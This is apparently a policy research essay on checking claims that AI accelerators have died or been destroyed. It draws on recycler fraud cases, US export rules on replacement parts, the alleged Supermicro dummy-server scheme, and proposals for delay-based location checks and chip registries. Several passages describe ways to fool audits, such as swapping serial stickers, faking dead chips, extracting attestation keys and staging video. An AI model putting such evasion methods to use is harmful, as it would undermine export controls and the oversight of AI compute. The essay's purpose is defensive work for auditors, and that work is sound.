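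### The iPhones that escaped the shredder

In November 2014 Apple hired GEEP Canada, an electronics recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy used iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. GEEP had to destroy each device within 45 days of receiving it and supply certificates of destruction, according to court records described in *The details on Apple's lawsuit against recycling processor* (Paben, 2020). *Apple iPhone Recycling Program Has Secrets* (Carr, 2024), a Bloomberg feature, describes a locked room at GEEP with cameras and a metal detector, from which Apple's representatives sometimes escorted the forklifts to the shredders.

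Apple also recorded the serial number of every device it shipped. Schwartz (2020), in *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm*, gives the totals for January 2015 to December 2017 as 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 Watches, or 576,916 devices in all. Apple compared its list with activity on mobile networks to find devices that were still in use after their supposed destruction. A phone sends a unique identifier when it joins a network, and Apple, as the manufacturer, could presumably match that identifier to a serial number.

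Apple concluded that GEEP had failed to recycle at least 99,975 devices, or 17.3% of the total. (Schwartz reports about 18%, which would fit if Apple left the Watches out of the total.) Apple checked its whole list, not a sample, so the result is a rate, though only for one recycler. It is also a minimum, because iPads without a cellular connection and phones broken up for parts never appear on a mobile network.

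Apple had been sending devices to GEEP for more than two and a half years when its auditors made a surprise visit in August 2017. They found discrepancies in GEEP's paperwork and two bins of intact Apple Watches in an area without cameras.

Apple also calculated that at least 11,766 pounds (5,337 kg) of its hardware had left the plant without being shredded. That is the weight of about 41,000 iPhone 6s at 129 g each, fewer than half the number that Apple found through identifiers. The weight may cover only the loads that investigators could trace, but an auditor who relied on weight alone could have missed most of the loss.

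According to Carr, somebody altered electronic records so that Apple's devices appeared as copper bearings and other materials, and the loads then went to a scrap broker 90 minutes away. This meant the thieves did not need to carry phones past the metal detector. Apple alleged that employees also manipulated the books to account for the missing weight. The broker's president denies any involvement and says he was only trading scrap metal.

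Apple and GEEP agree that somebody diverted the devices but disagree about who was responsible. GEEP blamed and sued three "rogue employees". Apple replied that they were senior managers and that GEEP was liable. Apple's suit was dismissed "without costs" in late January 2025, according to MacTech's *Lawsuit battle between Apple and GEEP Canada mysteriously disappears* (2025). No court decided who was responsible, so the figures above come from Apple's side of the dispute and not from a judgment.

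The cameras and the metal detector were suited to catching a worker with a phone in a pocket, but an employee with the authority to relabel a pallet could avoid both. Accelerators could leave the same way, since hundreds of GPU modules might weigh only a ton and a plant like GEEP's ships many tons of scrap. An auditor should therefore watch the shredder and also open some of the outgoing boxes, including those labeled as something other than GPUs.

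Carr describes redacted legal filings about another alleged theft, which Apple uncovered in 2015. It involved Apple devices and circuit boards at Tes-Amm, a recycler in Singapore. Workers allegedly mixed Apple's scrap with other scrap so that the plant's incoming and outgoing weights agreed. Apple also checks the mix of precious metals that recyclers recover from each batch. This check might reveal substitute scrap, since a ton of old power supplies should contain much less gold than a ton of phones. It could also detect substitution in a large batch of accelerators, but it would not identify the missing ones.

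### Why accelerators are less likely to reappear

Apple's check worked because a phone must identify itself to a network operator to be of much use. The buyers in China had no reason to prevent this, since they presumably did not know where the phones came from.

Software keys can have the same property. Paben reports that in 2015 Microsoft sued Global Electronic Recycling, a Phoenix company, over more than 70,000 Office key cards that the company was supposed to destroy but that were resold. The company said it had suspected an employee and alerted the police. The two sides settled in 2017 on undisclosed terms. Activating a copy of Office sends its key to Microsoft, although Microsoft may not have discovered the resale this way.

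An accelerator can run for years on a closed network. Whoever has it can avoid NVIDIA's attestation service and the warranty claims, sales listings and loan filings that might reveal its serial number.

Whether the people using the GPUs avoid support requests and attestation depends on who is cheating. If employees of a disposal firm steal 50 working GPUs and sell them to an honest cloud company, that company may well ask NVIDIA for support or offer attestation to its customers, and the serial numbers or keys will then reappear. An owner who reports 50 GPUs dead in order to run them secretly has a strong reason to keep them isolated.

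Apple was also the victim in its case, so it wanted to find the missing devices and had kept a good list of them. An owner who has falsely reported a chip dead will not look for it, so the auditor or the vendor has to keep the list and search for the chip.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *f* be the share of disposal claims that are false, and *d* the probability that an item which should be gone becomes visible to the investigator. The share that reappears is then

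*r* = *f* × *d*.

For phones, *d* is probably high. If it was 90% in Apple's case, the 17.3% that reappeared would imply that about 19% had escaped destruction. For accelerators, *d* could be very low. If an owner reports 800 GPUs destroyed but 160 of them still work, and each of those has a 2% chance of becoming visible within a year, the auditor can expect to see about three and has a 4% chance of seeing none. If each has only a 0.2% chance, the auditor has a 73% chance of seeing none.

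An auditor has little basis for estimating *d* for accelerators, so a count of reappearances can't be converted into a rate of false claims.

### Trackers hidden in monitors and printers

An investigator can also hide a tracker in an object that does not report its own position. *Scam Recycling* (Hopson and Puckett, 2016) describes how the Basel Action Network, which runs e-Stewards, did this with 205 discarded printers and monitors. Between July 2014 and February 2016, the network's staff delivered 152 of them to American recyclers, 51 to charity shops and two to retailers.

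The investigators documented their own chain of custody by filming the installation of each tracker, secretly filming the delivery, and recording the device's serial number. Most trackers became active once a day, determined their position from GPS satellites or the nearest cell tower, and sent it over the mobile network. If there was no signal, a tracker could store up to 10,000 positions and send them later. The main battery was attached to the monitor or printer separately, so pulling the tracker off would probably have disconnected the battery and caused a sudden drop in charge, which the investigators did not see.

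They chose the recyclers as a member of the public might, from state lists and Google searches for "computer recycling" and the name of a city, and did not consider certification. Of the 205 devices, 69 (34%) left the country, 37 of them for Hong Kong. The table shows the results by first recipient. The last column gives the range of true rates that would fit each count if the deliveries had been a random sample.

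| First recipient | Devices | Exported | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity or retailer | 53 | 8 | 15% | 8–27% |
| Uncertified recycler | 95 | 35 | 37% | 28–47% |
| R2 recycler | 48 | 23 | 48% | 34–62% |
| e-Stewards recycler | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11–60% |
| All recyclers | 152 | 61 | 40% | 33–48% |

(One recycler held both certifications, so its device appears in both rows.)

Hopson and Puckett emphasize that R2 recyclers did worse than the others, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The Basel Action Network also runs a certification that competes with R2. R2 allowed some exports that importing countries prohibit, so an R2 recycler whose equipment went abroad had not necessarily broken its standard. The study predates the current version of the standard, R2v3. Still, the results give no sign that R2 certification made export less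 likely in those years.

The 40% export rate is probably too low for the equipment tested, because trackers lasted 98 days on average and some may have failed before their device left the country. But it would be a mistake to apply the rate to GPUs. About half of the flat-screen monitors went abroad, compared with fewer than a fifth of the older, heavier tube monitors, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how much someone can earn from each kind of equipment.

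An exported monitor also does not always disprove a claim of disposal. The clearest contradictions involve 18 companies that strongly claimed to handle such waste only within the United States. They were a quarter of the export-chain companies that had websites. Even these 18 may have trusted a buyer who lied to them. Lingelbach (2017), in *With trackers, BAN ignores its own advice*, objects that reports naming recyclers in this way leave casual readers to presume that all of them are complicit. Hopson and Puckett accept that appearing in an export chain does not prove wrongdoing. The evidence is stronger against the last American company to hold a device, since it probably decided to export it. Hopson and Puckett identified 27 such companies, of which 17 were uncertified, nine had R2 certification and one belonged to e-Stewards.

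Total Reclaim, a Seattle recycler certified by e-Stewards, lost its certification for two years and apologized publicly after trackers showed that it was secretly sending flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong. Hopson and Puckett argue that site audits are poorly suited to catching such exports because a recycler can load a container at night or at a partner's premises. e-Stewards has since added trackers to its unannounced inspections.

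Some manufacturers now check their own recyclers in the same way. According to Resource Recycling, a trade publication, Dell and Samsung use the Basel Action Network's tracking service, and Samsung deployed 40 trackers in 2019. Forty trackers would have an 87% chance of revealing at least one case if recyclers diverted 5% of Samsung's devices, and a 33% chance if they diverted 1%.

### What a tracker could reveal about accelerators

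Trackers also have a long history in export enforcement. Maritime Professional notes that American law enforcement has used them for decades, and mentions a 1985 shipment of export-controlled equipment by Hughes Aircraft. An auditor could buy some dead GPU modules, hide trackers in them and send them through a disposal firm. Three difficulties would limit the results:

- The test covers the disposal firm and not the chip's owner. An owner who wants to keep using a working chip never hands it over, so no tracker will expose the false claim.
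- The bait has to be worth stealing. The Basel Action Network deliberately made its devices uneconomic to repair, but a dishonest employee would pick out GPUs that look repairable, and a module with an obvious hole in it would go straight into the shredder.
- A workshop may want only part of the module. If it removes the package and scraps the board, a tracker on the board will travel to the shredder while the die goes elsewhere.

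The last problem hardly arises with a printer. To rule it out for a GPU, somebody would have to inspect the remains or watch the destruction. A tracker that stops transmitting at a recycling plant is ambiguous for the same reason. The shredder may have destroyed the tracker and the die together, or somebody may have removed the die first.

### Containers labeled as scrap metal

The Basel Action Network's 2025 investigation relied more on shipping records and used trackers only for selected shipments. *Following the Smoke* (Basel Action Network, 2025) reports that ten American companies appear to have exported more than 10,000 containers of possible electronic waste, worth over $1 billion, between January 2023 and February 2025. Most of it went to Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), many Chinese waste businesses had moved to Southeast Asia after China banned imports of foreign waste in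 2017.

Investigators documented containers being loaded at recycling yards and matched their identification numbers to arrivals at Malaysian ports (Snowden, 2025, *BAN report links brokers to surge in US e-scrap exports*). Trade data suggested that the companies often declared their loads as "unwrought aluminum", "scrap metal" or "new electronics".

Eight of the ten companies held R2v3 certification for at least one facility. The ten are examples that the Basel Action Network describes as among the largest operators, so this figure does not show what share of certified recyclers export waste. The network does not accuse the companies of specific crimes. SERI, which runs R2v3, said it would treat the information as a tip.

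The investigation also included trackers in devices dropped off at Best Buy, an American electronics retailer, and some of these devices later turned up in overseas shipments. Best Buy requires its recyclers to hold R2 or e-Stewards certification and to undergo recurring audits, which also cover the companies the recyclers sell to. Goods that customers return as faulty can also end up abroad. *Faulty appliances returned to UK supermarkets found at e-waste dump in Ghana* (Jordan, Quashie-Idun and Anane, 2026) reports a recent case.

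This kind of evidence mainly helps an auditor choose where to look. A container number links a shipment to a yard and a port, but not to individual chips. Snowden's figure of about 169,000 tonnes works out at roughly 17 tonnes per container. A thousand GPU modules at 2 kg each would make up about an eighth of that load, and an inspector who opened the doors might see only old printers. As with the copper bearings at GEEP, the party that might be lying supplies the description on the shipping papers.

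The quantity of retired AI hardware in these channels is likely to grow. Basel Action Network's *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) projects that 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of AI-driven equipment could be retired each year by 2030. That total includes cooling and power equipment, as well as phones and PCs that AI makes obsolete. The projection does not show what happens to retired accelerators.

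### A conviction for false claims about recycling

A criminal conviction is better evidence than a dropped lawsuit because prosecutors have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. A legal memo in Hopson and Puckett's report cites *United States v. Executive Recycling*. The court convicted a recycling company and its officers over illegal exports of electronic waste and for using the mail and the internet to send false claims that they recycled responsibly. The case shows that recyclers sometimes lie about disposal, but not how often, since prosecutors choose which cases to bring.

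The memo also argues that a recycler can be liable for a false claim about exports even if the export itself is legal. The same could apply to an owner who is free to move a GPU to another building but tells the authorities that it is dead. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. If a law required owners to report chip deaths to such an agency, a deliberate lie could lead to prosecution without any new rule about where chips may go.

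The prosecutor would still have to show that the chip worked and that whoever reported it as failed or destroyed knew this. A signature from the chip's attestation key, dated after the report, could prove that the chip worked. Proving knowledge would be harder, because a company could blame a few employees, as GEEP did. Reports of failed or destroyed chips should therefore name the person who examined the chip and the person who approved the report, so that investigators know whom to question if the chip turns up again.

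## Export-control rules on replaced parts and inspections of chips abroad

When a vendor replaces a failed accelerator in another country, US export rules often require the old one to be destroyed or sent back. US officials also visit buyers abroad to confirm that exported servers are where the exporter said they were. Both could help check a claim that a chip no longer works, although the government uses them mainly to keep advanced chips away from China.

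### One new chip for each old one

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers them. An exporter needs a BIS license to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. A license exception allows a shipment without a license if it meets certain conditions, and License Exception RPL is the one for repairs. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the government's online text of the rule, had these main conditions for parts in August 2026:

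- The new part must replace one part in equipment that is already abroad and needs immediate repair.
- The equipment must have reached its location lawfully, and nobody may have broken the conditions of the original authorization.
- The new part must not improve the equipment, so a vendor could not replace an H100 with an H200, which has more memory.
- Exporters may not build up a stock of spares abroad. If the original authorization included spares, they may replace those that repairs have used up.
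- Somebody must destroy the old part abroad or promptly return it to the supplier of the new one, or to a foreign firm that the supplier effectively controls.

A GPU module probably counts as a part, because the rule gives circuit boards with their components as an example of one. A whole server may come under a separate, stricter paragraph on defective equipment. That paragraph excludes equipment worn out through normal use, and for most destinations it lets the vendor charge only for transport and labor.

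Without the last condition, an owner could use false claims to collect extra chips. Suppose an owner abroad has 1,000 licensed H100s. At the Delta cluster's replacement rate of 0.82% a year, about 25 will fail in three years. The owner reports 125 failures and receives 125 replacements. If it keeps the 100 working chips it reported as failed, it has 1,100 working chips. The owner gains nothing if the vendor requires the return of all 125 chips reported as failed.

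RPL also prevents a customer from storing a failed GPU, which Dell's contract for keeping GPUs would otherwise allow. But the rule gives no deadline for a "prompt" return and does not explain what counts as destroying a part. A customer might saw through only the board, leaving the die intact, and claim to have complied.

These duties apply only when an exporter relies on RPL. They do not cover a GPU that fails in the United States, a replacement sent to a country for which the chip needs no license, or a failed chip that nobody replaces. An owner who wants to hide a working chip can avoid these duties by not requesting a replacement.

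### Whether the exception covers advanced AI chips

Exporters cannot use most BIS license exceptions to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China, or to companies headquartered in some of those countries. The restriction covers chips classified as 3A090, servers classified as 4A090 and some related products. BIS's *License Exceptions*, in the text in force in December 2025, lists the few exceptions that remain available. License exception RPL is on the list for all of these products, so an exporter could in principle use it even for a GPU in China.

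RPL's condition of lawful export excludes many of the GPUs in China. Reuters reported in 2025 that NVIDIA cannot legally replace restricted chips there. That is clearly right for smuggled chips, but the text of RPL seems to allow a replacement for an A100 that a Chinese company bought before the ban of September 2022, unless another rule bars that customer. BIS can also write into a license that any replacement needs its own license, which rules out RPL for that equipment.

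NVIDIA says it "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems, according to a statement in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. If a smuggled GPU really fails, its owner will therefore probably have no RMA or replacement record to offer as evidence. An independent repair shop may be the only other party that knows about the failure.

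RPL could also prompt a location check each time a GPU fails. A company that ships a replacement from a third country must make sure the equipment reached its present location in accordance with US law and is still in lawful use. The rule does not specify how. Depending on how careful it is, a vendor might ask for a signed attestation from the other GPUs in the server or just accept an email.

### No certificate for AI chips

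Paragraph (c) of the rule requires exporters to keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned, but only for a few kinds of goods, which do not include AI accelerators. The table compares the rule's specific requirements.

| Goods | Special record | Serial number required? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain military items, explosives detectors and concealed-object detectors | Description and location of the old item, type of repair, certification of its destruction or return, recipients, quantity and country | No |
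| Certain firearms temporarily in the United States for servicing or replacement | Invoice or similar document for customs, with a full description | Yes |
| AI accelerators | None | No |

The general recordkeeping rules in part 762 of the regulations still apply to AI accelerators. They require exporters to keep transaction documents, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years and to produce them if BIS asks. A vendor's file on a replaced GPU might therefore contain a waybill for the old module or a letter from the customer promising to destroy it, but it might contain neither, because no rule requires a particular form of proof.

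An exporter that uses a license exception certifies that it has met all the conditions. A vendor that ships a new GPU under RPL therefore takes legal responsibility for what happens to the old one, and has a reason to collect some evidence in case BIS asks. But the certification covers the whole transaction, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to a particular chip would have to find the record of that chip in the vendor's files.

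BIS could fix much of this by adding 3A090 and 4A090 to the list in paragraph (c). The certification would also need to include the old module's serial number, which the paragraph does not require even for military items. The rule already requires serial numbers for firearms, so the idea would be familiar to exporters.

Customs data could help auditors check reported totals of failed chips. Exporters that have to file an electronic declaration must enter the license exception code and the product's classification, so the US government should be able to count declared RPL shipments of AI chips to each country. If a country's data centers reported 2,000 failed chips in a year and the declarations showed 300 replacements, an auditor could ask about the difference. The comparison would be rough because one declaration can cover many products, and replacements that come from repair lines in Asia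 or Mexico may never appear in US export data.

### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a government visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter named. BIS makes some of these visits before it grants a license, to find out whether the buyer is a real company with a plausible use for the goods. It makes others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery. BIS has officers at some US embassies and can send agents from the United States.

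A post-shipment verification of AI servers would start from the exporter's list of serial numbers. The officer visits the declared site, asks to see the servers, compares their labels with the list and questions the staff. The visit is on the owner's premises and often by appointment, so the owner can choose who answers the questions and what is in the room.

There seems to be no recent public count of BIS checks on AI chips, so nobody outside the government can estimate what share of exported servers an officer has seen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that BIS struggles even with its existing methods because its budget is relatively small and its technology outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects part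 of the shortfall to remain. If inspectors cannot visit every buyer, they are unlikely to have time to examine every failed chip.

### The dummy servers in Southeast Asia

In a US criminal case, prosecutors describe an elaborate attempt to deceive those carrying out such an inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of servers with NVIDIA GPUs to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant.

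Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea makes the general account much more credible, but most of the details below are still allegations.

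According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

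Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

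To pass a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with non-working dummy servers. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense. Sun later reported that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

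BIS sent its own officer in December 2025. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, put the stickers on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. Sun met the officer under the name "Michael" and claimed to work for the buyer's law firm.

Prosecutors do not seem to have explained publicly how anyone discovered the decoys. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker at work, and the Department of Justice published stills from the footage. In its announcement, the department did not say who ran the cameras, when investigators obtained the recordings or whether the BIS officer noticed anything odd. The indictment quotes many of the defendants' private messages, so investigators may have learned of the decoys from a phone.

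How much this case supports trusting inspections depends on whether the officer saw through the dummies. If so, a single visit defeated a plan that had fooled or bypassed a company's auditors. If the evidence came from cameras and phones, the visit may have added little except a false statement that prosecutors could charge. In either case, the August audit appears to have failed, and the buyer received new orders within days of it.

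Electricity would have been a useful cross-check. At about 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 eight-GPU servers need about 21 megawatts, before cooling. A buyer who planned to run them should have had a contract for that much power, and an auditor could have asked the utility to confirm it. The false leases were presumably meant to satisfy this kind of check, but it is harder to fake a landlord or utility that the auditor calls directly than to fake a document.

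### Why a dead chip makes an easier decoy

The dummy servers in Southeast Asia had to pass for working ones, so an inspector who plugged one in would have found within minutes that it was fake. If the owner had claimed that the servers had failed, a dummy that did not turn on would have matched that claim.

The table shows which tests would expose three kinds of deception. Its entries are inferences, and they assume that the inspector chooses the object and can handle it freely.

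| Test | Empty housing presented as working | Empty housing presented as dead | Another dead chip under a false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Not exposed if the sticker is genuine | Not exposed if the sticker is genuine | Not exposed if the sticker is genuine |
| Switch it on | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Open it and X-ray the packages | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
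| Request a signature | Exposed | No information | No information |
| Read each die's ECID | Exposed | Uncertain, since a dead die may not respond either | Exposed if the die responds and a factory record exists |

Reading labels is the easiest test but also the weakest. Somebody with a hair dryer can move a genuine sticker to another machine, and its serial number will still match the exporter's list, so an inspector who only compares numbers would not detect the swap.

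If the owner says a chip is dead, an inspector needs tests that don't require a working chip, such as an X-ray. The inspector should also install the module in a server known to work, or watch someone else do it. NVIDIA asks customers to make a similar swap before a return. The owner's claim is false if the module starts up, but a failure shows only that the module doesn't work in a good server, not whether a workshop could repair it.

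Such an examination takes more equipment and skill than a tour of a warehouse. Export officers would probably need help from the vendor or a laboratory, and the vendor may not be neutral if its own employees took part in the deception.

### Insiders at several companies

Employees of several companies in a supply chain can cooperate to divert servers to China, as prosecutors allege happened in Taiwan. In August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. Of these, 74 reached China, 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and the rest directly, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times (2026). The authorities stopped the other 56 at the border. If each server held eight GPUs, about 590 reached China.

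Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary had rules that should have prevented this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the subsidiary sold B300 systems only to approved buyers, who had to promise in writing not to re-export them. An order for eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection led by representatives of both companies. Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader, obtained approval and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron, a Supermicro distributor, placed the order for Flying Tiger.

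A buyer could avoid inspection under this threshold by ordering seven servers at a time, receiving 56 GPUs with each order. That loophole should not have mattered here, because an order for 130 was far above the threshold. Prosecutors say insiders helped. According to Focus Taiwan, the defendants include an NVIDIA distribution manager, two Supermicro sales managers, Albatron's chief executive, a project manager at Chief Telecom (which rents out data-center space) and the head of a customs broker. Prosecutors call the NVIDIA manager the "key figure", responsible for authorizing the release of the GPUs, according to an AP report published by PBS, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. A court has yet to test these accusations.

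If these claims are true, they weaken an assumption that auditors often have to make, that records from different companies are independent evidence. The trace of a Gigabyte rack to Shanghai was persuasive because the records came from parties with different interests. In Taiwan, an auditor might have found that documents from the vendor, server maker, distributor, data center and customs broker all agreed, but those documents would still have been worthless as evidence if someone at each company had a share in the profits.

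The same could happen when an owner claims that a chip has died. A vendor's support engineer could approve an RMA for a working GPU, and an accomplice at the repair line could record its arrival. That would take more people than a false statement by the owner alone, and each of them could confess or leave messages on a phone. An auditor can make collusion harder by choosing the inspector at short notice and asking different employees for the same record. For example, the auditor could ask the vendor's headquarters to confirm what its local office reported.

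The Taiwanese case also shows that legal risk depends on the country. Prosecutors say that breaching the US chip restrictions is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so their case has to rest on other offenses. Falsely reporting to a US agency that a chip no longer works may be a crime, but telling the same lie to a private auditor in another country might only break a contract. A government that wants truthful reports from abroad would have to make truthful reporting a condition of the export, or persuade the other country to make false reports illegal.

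### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Since visits are expensive, several proposals would have inspectors check chips remotely. Avellar compares three ways of confirming where a chip is, all of which could start within about a year:

- On-site inspections are effective but take a lot of labor, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports.
- Video inspections, in which an auditor can direct somebody with a camera around the site, are cheaper but easier to stage. An owner could even use AI to generate the video.
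- Delay-based checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. They are fairly cheap and can run almost continuously, but they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

The delay-based check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, whose location the auditor knows, asks the chip for a signed reply, as in ordinary attestation. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark satisfies

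*d* ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The division by two accounts for the return journey. A reply after 6 milliseconds means that the chip is within 900 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a landmark in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. Over ordinary optical fiber, where light travels about a third more slowly, it would need at least 26.

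An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot seem to be in Singapore. The time the chip takes to sign the reply also counts as distance, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum possible distance. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which introduced the idea for these chips, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to be useful for export controls. It also concludes that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap.

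The guarantee depends on the key staying inside the chip. If somebody extracted the key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in the chip's place. A separate security chip that held the key could do the same.

### What silence means

The delay-based location check cannot confirm that an unresponsive chip has failed, because a working chip that its owner hides and keeps off the network would not respond either.

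Replies from a chip and its neighbors can help an auditor work out why the chip stopped responding. Suppose seven GPUs in a server near Johor, in Malaysia, keep responding after the eighth stops. The auditor then knows that the server has stayed in place, which fits a failed GPU better than a stolen server, though somebody could have removed the one module. If all eight stop within a minute, a power fault or a move is more likely than eight separate failures. The last reply also shows the latest time the chip was known to be working near the declared site, which an inspector can compare with the owner's account.

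Avellar suggests using delay-based checks first and following up anomalies with video or a visit. Every real failure would then count as an anomaly. At Delta's replacement rate, an owner with 100,000 H100s would have about 16 failures a week, plus many brief outages that a restart fixes. An inspector could not visit the site for every anomaly.

Live video could confirm within a day or so that the owner has an object with the right label. The auditor would choose the module, watch somebody remove its cooler and ask for views from particular angles. Unexpected requests make a prepared recording useless, but they are a weaker defense against video that AI generates live. Genuine video could reveal that a package is missing, but it shows mainly surfaces, so it cannot establish which die is inside a closed package. The owner could also fake an ECID reading, because they would control the instrument.

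The owner could keep the dead modules in a sealed container until an inspector visits. At 16 modules a week, about 200 would accumulate in three months. The inspector would check the seals, examine some or all of the modules and then watch their destruction. (The worked reconciliation covers how many to examine.) Each module would have to go into the container soon after its log ended. Otherwise, the owner could run a working chip without a log for up to three months and put other remains in its place the week of the visit.

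Only an on-site inspection can combine an X-ray, an ECID reading and an attempt to start the module. Its main limit is access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin physical inspections immediately, without the on-chip mechanisms that location checks rely on, but would need to enter data centers. Companies may worry about their secrets, and governments about foreign officials on their territory. For dead modules, the owner can partly avoid this problem by bringing them to a room outside the data hall, where the inspector would see the remains but not the racks they came from.

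Avellar proposes that independent auditors accredited by BIS could share the work. No such accreditation exists yet. If BIS created one, it could require auditors to know how to examine failed hardware as well as count servers. In the August 2025 audit, the compliance employee worked for the seller and the buyer paid for the entertainment, which suggests that neither party should choose or pay the auditors.

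### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make some of these checks compulsory and require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for "chip security mechanisms". The bill had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House at the time of ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. According to that report, exporters could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic physical inspections, but would probably rely mainly on location checks. GeoComply has a commercial interest in that forecast because it sells location-checking technology, but the low cost of such checks makes the forecast plausible.

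The mandate to set standards does not settle what happens when a chip fails or is destroyed. Commerce would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding to location checks before the exporter must report it, and what evidence would then justify removing it from the list. These details would matter more once location checks became routine. Today, a smuggler can keep a diverted server in its records and hope that nobody comes to inspect it. If every chip had to respond daily, the smuggler would have to explain why a chip had stopped responding, and the simplest explanation would be that it had failed. If Commerce accepted that explanation without requiring an examination of the remains, the location checks would lose much of their benefit.

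## Proposed chip registries and treaty rules for accidental loss

A government chip registry would record each chip's unique identifier, owner, location and status. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains how chips would be added to such a registry but says little about when or how to remove dead ones. Arms-control agreements have had to set removal rules for missiles, tanks and nuclear material, and their rules on accidents are the closest legal precedents.

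### Shavit's directory of chip owners

Shavit wants governments to be able to check that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips, so they would need a complete list of those chips. An owner who kept 5,000 chips off the list could train on them and pass every inspection.

The directory would start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, and Shavit proposes that an international consortium monitor them. The wafers then go to other firms for cutting and packaging. If wafers or dies disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its final owner, its ID and the owner's name would go into the directory. Unlike a foundry's own records, the directory would cover ownership as well as production.

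Shavit's main text makes two points about the end of a chip's life. The directory must stay up to date when chips are resold or damaged, and if one owner reports many chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying. Shavit calls this scenario rare, which is fair for a fire that destroys a whole data center, but ordinary failures happen every week and an owner could spread false claims among them. Shavit does not specify how soon an owner must report a dead chip, who may change its entry, what evidence they need, or how many losses should trigger an investigation.

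Random inspections would help keep the directory accurate. An inspector would ask for a particular chip, compare its serial number with the directory, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An owner who had secretly sold the chip couldn't produce it. But if inspectors selected only from chips listed as working, an owner could avoid all later inspections of a chip by falsely reporting that it had failed. Inspectors should therefore also select from chips reported as failed, until an independent observer has watched their destruction.

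### Destroying a chip to destroy its log

An owner may also want to destroy a chip to hide what it has computed. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the part of the AI model in its memory. Inspectors later use the hash to check the owner's account of the training run. The chip can store the hash in its own permanent memory, which suits data centers with no outside connection, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the only copy is on the chip, shredding the chip destroys the evidence. Examining the remains would reveal nothing wrong, because the chip really was destroyed.

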